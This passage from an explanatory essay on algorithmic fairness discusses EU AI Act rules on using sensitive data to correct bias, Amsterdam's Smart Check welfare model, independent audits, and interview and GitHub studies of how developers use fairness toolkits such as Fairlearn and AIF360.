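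Amsterdam had already done much of what Article 10 requires, and the problem appeared only in the pilot. The Act has other safeguards, including human oversight and monitoring once a system is in use. Balayn and Gürses's objection therefore applies more strongly to the policy documents they reviewed in 2021 than to the final law. Their worry about the power of providers still applies, because providers of most systems on the high-risk list, including those for benefits, assess their own compliance. In *Misguided*, they welcomed the way the Act divides responsibility among companies, but doubted that its monitoring rules and standards could cope with constant updates.

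The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, changed the rules on using sensitive data to correct bias. EU data protection law tightly restricts the use of sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, religion or health. Sex, age and nationality are not in this category. The original Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias when strictly necessary. According to a law firm's summary, Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), providers and deployers of all AI systems and models may now do so. The Commission had also wanted to relax the test from "strictly necessary" to "necessary". In January 2026, the EU's data protection bodies recommended keeping the stricter wording, and lawmakers restored it.

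Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, another law firm's summary, lists further conditions. Sensitive data may be used only if synthetic or anonymised data is inadequate for the task, and whoever uses it must protect it, limit its reuse and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Deleting the data works if the bias does not return, but in Amsterdam it only seemed to have gone before the pilot. A city in that position that had deleted its sensitive data might have to collect it again to find out that the bias had returned.

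As of December 2026, this permission lets companies use sensitive data to correct bias, but the duties in Article 10, including the duty to look for bias, are not yet binding. Those duties will apply to systems on the Act's high-risk list from 2 December 2027 and to AI in certain regulated products from 2028. Balayn and Gürses had asked for hard limits on access to sensitive data. The Omnibus keeps a strict test for using it but allows many more organisations to rely on that test.

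### Independent audits and the case for intervening

Balayn and Gürses accept debiasing only for the narrow uses that researchers have studied. These are mostly decisions about individuals, such as loans, hiring and bail, where the records have clear columns and a metric exists. Other uses may have no debiasing method. For example, Google's image-recognition software was more likely to mistake a thermometer for a gun when a darker-skinned hand held it. According to Balayn and Gürses, the company could do little except require greater certainty before the software used the label "gun".

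They want policymakers to shift their attention from debiasing to bias audits by people independent of the provider. An audit can expose discrimination even when nobody knows how to correct it. They recommend that affected people be able to trigger an audit, and that auditors examine a system's purpose as well as its outputs. If many organisations use the same online service, each should have it audited in its own setting.

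One reply is that auditors and developers cannot measure bias without knowing who belongs to which group. Amsterdam kept nationality out of its model but needed it to find the bias and calculate the weights. In Barcelona, missing data on gender hampered the audit. Balayn and Gürses acknowledge this tension, and the limits they propose would apply to auditors too.

One possible compromise is the method used in the Amsterdam investigation. The journalists sent their tests to the city, which ran them on the real records and returned only totals. This let outsiders compare applicants by sex, age, citizenship and parenthood without seeing anyone's file. But they had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results.

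Another reply is that leaving a model uncorrected is not neutral. Hilde Weerts and colleagues make the legal case for this in *The Neutrality Fallacy* (2024). EU law permits positive action, meaning measures that favour a disadvantaged group, but only under strict conditions set by the Court of Justice. If reweighting counted as positive action, organisations would face a heavy burden in justifying it. Weerts and colleagues argue that such corrections often just prevent discrimination that the model would otherwise cause. Calling them favours assumes that the uncorrected model treats people fairly. They suggest that organisations should have a positive duty to prevent harm, in addition to the duty not to discriminate.

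This is a good answer to anyone who would use the model uncorrected. Balayn and Gürses would sometimes prefer not to use the model at all, but that can also lead to discrimination. When Amsterdam abandoned Smart Check, it returned to caseworkers who, by the city's own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a decision to go back to the analog process", with biases of its own. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the old process was discriminatory and said her group had always said so. The city promised a report on its caseworkers' biases but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

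## Do fairness toolkits make developers overlook other harms?

A developer can install a fairness toolkit and compute a range of metrics with a few lines of code. Balayn and three colleagues at Delft interviewed 30 practitioners to find out whether this convenience leads developers to overlook harms that no metric covers. They saw no sign that it does, but many participants trusted the metrics too readily.

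### Thirty interviews

Balayn and colleagues recruited participants from April to June 2022 through personal contacts, social media and the toolkits' chat channels. Eleven had used Fairlearn, nine had used AIF360, and ten had no practical experience with fairness methods. All but two had worked with machine learning for five years or less.

Each participant received a dataset and a brief from an imaginary hospital that wanted to cut costs by predicting which patients would return within 30 days. Participants described aloud how they would investigate, and the interviewers supplied ready-made code for the steps they mentioned. Those who already knew a toolkit did only this task, with the toolkit available. Newcomers did it without one, then took a tutorial on either Fairlearn or AIF360 and did a second task, for an insurer that wanted to set prices by predicting how much medical care people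 would use.

The researchers chose and altered the two datasets so that a careful developer could find many problems. Balayn and colleagues list them in a supplement, including these:

| Problem | Hospital task | Insurance task |
|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced data | 74% of patients are White | 80% of people are White |
| Stand-in for race | Region | Poverty status |
| Crude categories | Two genders, three age groups | Race is White or non-White |
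| Questionable goal | Arbitrary 30-day limit | Higher prices for people who need more care |
| Trap in data cleaning | Gaps linked to weight and medical speciality | Weight missing mainly for women |

The interviewers did not start by asking participants about their experience with fairness, to avoid steering them. They also waited until the newcomers had finished both tasks before asking them about harms they had missed.

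### What the toolkits changed

Before the tutorial, most newcomers did not consider whether a model's outputs might be unfair, although three compared results across groups of patients without knowing that a metric for this existed. After it, they discussed unfair outputs, weighed metrics against each other and against accuracy, and considered ways to correct the model. One said the tutorial had shown that the problem was not only in the dataset and that "there's bias everywhere". Participants who already knew a toolkit valued it mainly for saving time and helping them explain fairness to business colleagues who could not code.

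But 12 of the 30 participants used the toolkits uncritically. They ran every available metric without asking which ones suited the task, or declared a model satisfactory once an arbitrarily chosen metric reached a certain value. They included 6 of the 10 newcomers, 4 of the 9 participants with more experience of fairness methods, and 2 of the 11 with the most. Many of the experienced participants saw this danger. One said that fairness "for many companies is just a small checkbox", the source of the image in the study's title. Another thought toolkits had the opposite effect, because their many options teach people how difficult fairness is.

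The "checkbox culture" that Balayn and colleagues describe is therefore a narrow view of distributive unfairness, in which a developer mistakes a good score for a fair allocation. They found no evidence that the toolkits had influenced anyone, for better or worse, on other harms, such as those arising from a system's purpose or from the working conditions of the people who label its data.

The interviews also don't show that toolkits made newcomers less thoughtful about unfairness, since most had hardly considered it before the tutorial. A developer who computes a badly chosen metric has at least compared groups. The greater risk is that a company then deploys the model because of its score, but the interviews could not show whether this happens.

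### Training and employers

Participants used the same toolkits very differently, so the researchers looked for other explanations. How people had learned about fairness seemed to matter a great deal. All ten participants who had discussed it with researchers or in interdisciplinary teams chose metrics to suit the task. Seven of the ten newcomers looked at every metric without considering what it meant, as did half of those who had learned about metrics mainly from code.

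Formal teaching did not always help. One participant whose course had worked through real cases identified several harms, while four who had taken ethics courses that introduced toolkits mentioned none. Three participants had learned about AI's energy use from a well-known paper on large language models, and wrongly concluded that only those models had the problem.

Participants said that their employers also affected how they dealt with harms. Many said that their organisations set no requirements about harm and left it unclear who was responsible. Several dealt with harms voluntarily, on top of their normal work. When participants reported a problem, the people who had commissioned the model usually still decided whether to deploy it. One participant recalled telling a manager at a job interview that a music service should recommend music worth hearing, and learning that "this company is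 all about revenue".

A developer might settle for a metric because it is the only part of the job the employer allows time for. The interviews could not test this, since they used an imaginary hospital with no managers or deadlines. If this is true, a better toolkit would not solve the problem. For this reason, Balayn and colleagues also call for changes to training, company procedures and regulation.

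### How much the interviews can prove

The participants were unpaid volunteers, and most took part to learn about algorithmic harms or to help research. Some came from the toolkits' own communities, and one apparently helped develop Fairlearn. The participants were probably more interested in fairness than most developers, so uncritical use of toolkits may be more common among developers in general than it was in this group.

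The before-and-after comparison included ten people, five for each toolkit. No control group did both tasks without the tutorial, so practice on the hospital task, or something about the insurance task, may explain part of the change. The tutorial taught the idea of fairness metrics along with the software, and the same lesson without a toolkit might have had the same effect.

The interviewers may also have influenced the participants' answers. While participants worked, the interviewers asked about steps that could cause harm, such as rebalancing the data. When asked whether seeing the toolkit had changed their view of harms, one newcomer said yes, but "more after this discussion altogether". Others also credited the conversation more than the toolkit. This supports the researchers' belief in learning through discussion, but makes it impossible to tell how much the toolkit itself contributed.

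The differences by experience are also uncertain. Even if experience made no difference, a gap as large as 6 of 10 versus 2 of 11 would arise by chance about one time in twelve. People who stay in the field for years may also have been more critical from the start. Finding no effect on wider harms is also weak evidence that none exists, because a two-hour session with ten newcomers could easily miss a modest effect or one that develops over months. Balayn and colleagues describe the study as a first qualitative investigation and ask for quantitative work to check it.

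### What else developers worry about

In *Harmful Impacts of ML*, Balayn and Gadiraju (2025) interviewed 30 developers about their concerns over wider harms, including inappropriate datasets and energy-intensive infrastructure. They found no common standard in what developers worried about or how they responded.

The toolkit study and the 2025 paper almost certainly use the same 30 interviews. A chapter of Balayn's 2023 thesis covers the same subject as the 2025 paper and reaches the same conclusions, so the paper appears to be a later version of it. The chapter and the toolkit study have identical participant tables, and both report 2,207 minutes of recordings from the same three months of 2022. The 2025 paper is therefore a second analysis of the same interviews and cannot independently confirm the toolkit study's findings.

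It does add detail, which the thesis gives at length. Developers held many views that Balayn considers mistaken:

- Nine believed that fairness always comes at the expense of accuracy.
- Three in ten assumed that a dataset that mirrors the world will produce a fair model.
- Three would simply have dropped the protected attribute.
- Five proposed leaving poorly represented groups out of the data and the model.

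For any given step in preparing data or building a model, at most three of the 30 developers mentioned that it could cause harm. These steps included data cleaning, even though deleting the incomplete records from the insurance data would have removed mainly women.

Developers also disagreed about what counts as harm. Some would have accepted a less accurate model to save energy, while others thought the energy use was harmless as long as the system was useful. Only three discussed the working conditions of the people who label data, but not everyone had time to answer every question, so the rest weren't necessarily indifferent.

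Some participants thought beyond the model. One described a system for allocating poverty benefits in Southern California that rejected Hispanic applicants more often because many had trouble with an English form. The solution was to offer the form in Spanish rather than change the model. Another would avoid machine learning wherever rules change quickly, because developers become afraid to touch a model that works. Three said they might recommend against deploying a harmful system, or at least make the harm clear to whoever made the decision.

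These findings suggest that developers overlook many harms whether or not they use a toolkit. This makes it harder to blame the toolkits, but it also means that developers using a toolkit limited to metrics will still overlook most of these harms.

### Evidence from other researchers

In an earlier study, *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022), Wesley Deng and colleagues found, as Balayn's team did, that toolkits help people learn about fairness but give them too little guidance on what to measure. Some participants changed the problem they were solving to fit the tools.

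The two studies differ on how well newcomers know their own limits. Deng and colleagues found that newcomers given a college admissions scenario recognised gaps in their knowledge and wanted help from subject experts. Balayn reports that only a few of her participants did the same, although just four of the 30 knew anything about healthcare. The difference may be smaller than it sounds, because the supplement to her toolkit study lists nine people who would consult experts or the law when choosing a metric.

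Both teams watched people work on invented tasks. In *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025) instead studied code that developers had shared on GitHub. In March 2025 they searched for projects that used any of 13 fairness libraries, including Fairlearn and AIF360. They kept 204 of the 1,885 candidates, and the projects they dropped included some that imported a library but never used it.

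Some of the 204 were learning exercises, and others addressed real problems in areas such as law, business and healthcare. Developers measured fairness between groups far more than fairness to individuals or subgroups. They most often corrected models by adding fairness constraints during training.

Das and colleagues also analysed 4,212 bug reports, questions and comments about the libraries. Users struggled to work out what fairness meant in their situation, asked which method to choose, and did not know how to check the results of debiasing. This fits Balayn's finding that a toolkit cannot replace training. But developers who take a metric at face value have no reason to ask about it, so the analysis may miss them.

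The GitHub study cannot show whether toolkits draw developers' attention away from other concerns. It has no comparison group of projects without a toolkit, and a developer's doubts about a system's purpose may not appear in the code. Its counts of how developers use the libraries also call for some caution. Das and colleagues report that about two-thirds of the projects applied the libraries to training data, but their first example only called a function that converts files, which they acknowledge has no effect on fairness.

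### Fairlearn's answer

The people who maintain Fairlearn share much of Balayn's critique. In *Fairlearn*, which was not a reply to her, Weerts, Dudík and colleagues (2023) call fairness a sociotechnical challenge and say that nobody can fully "de-bias" a system or guarantee that it is fair. They want to help developers find out who might be harmed and weigh possible remedies, which may sometimes mean arguing against using the system at all.

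They deliberately put guidance on social context in the same documentation pages that explain the code. They also warn about the abstraction traps that Selbst and colleagues described, and point out fairness problems in popular practice datasets. They try to base each worked example on a realistic use and on real harm to people.

Fairlearn's main tool breaks down any performance measure by group, so a developer can see where a model does badly. But the library also has functions that reduce a comparison to a single number. For the lender's original model, the demographic parity function would return 0.18 and the equalised odds function would return 0. A developer in a hurry could report whichever looked better. Fairlearn also concentrates on just two types of harm: unfair allocation of resources and worse performance for some groups.

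It is unclear whether the guidance changes what developers do. Balayn and colleagues write that users do not always seem to heed Fairlearn's warnings, but their evidence is thin. The newcomers never saw the warnings, because the session was too short to explore the toolkit. Among those who already knew a toolkit, Fairlearn users thought about harms in much the same way as AIF360 users. That suggests the guidance had little effect, but the groups were small and people had chosen their own toolkit.

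Participants mostly chose between toolkits on practical grounds, such as whether the software worked with their existing code and how quickly bugs were fixed. The only participant quoted in the supplement as preferring Fairlearn for its social guidance had apparently worked on it. Another participant learned directly from a Fairlearn developer, who came to run workshops and warned that putting fairness into code achieves nothing if people don't understand what they are doing.

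Balayn and colleagues suggest making warnings harder to miss, for instance with pop-up messages, checks that users have considered possible harms, or training before first use. They did not test these ideas, and they acknowledge that users might treat the new features as checkboxes too.
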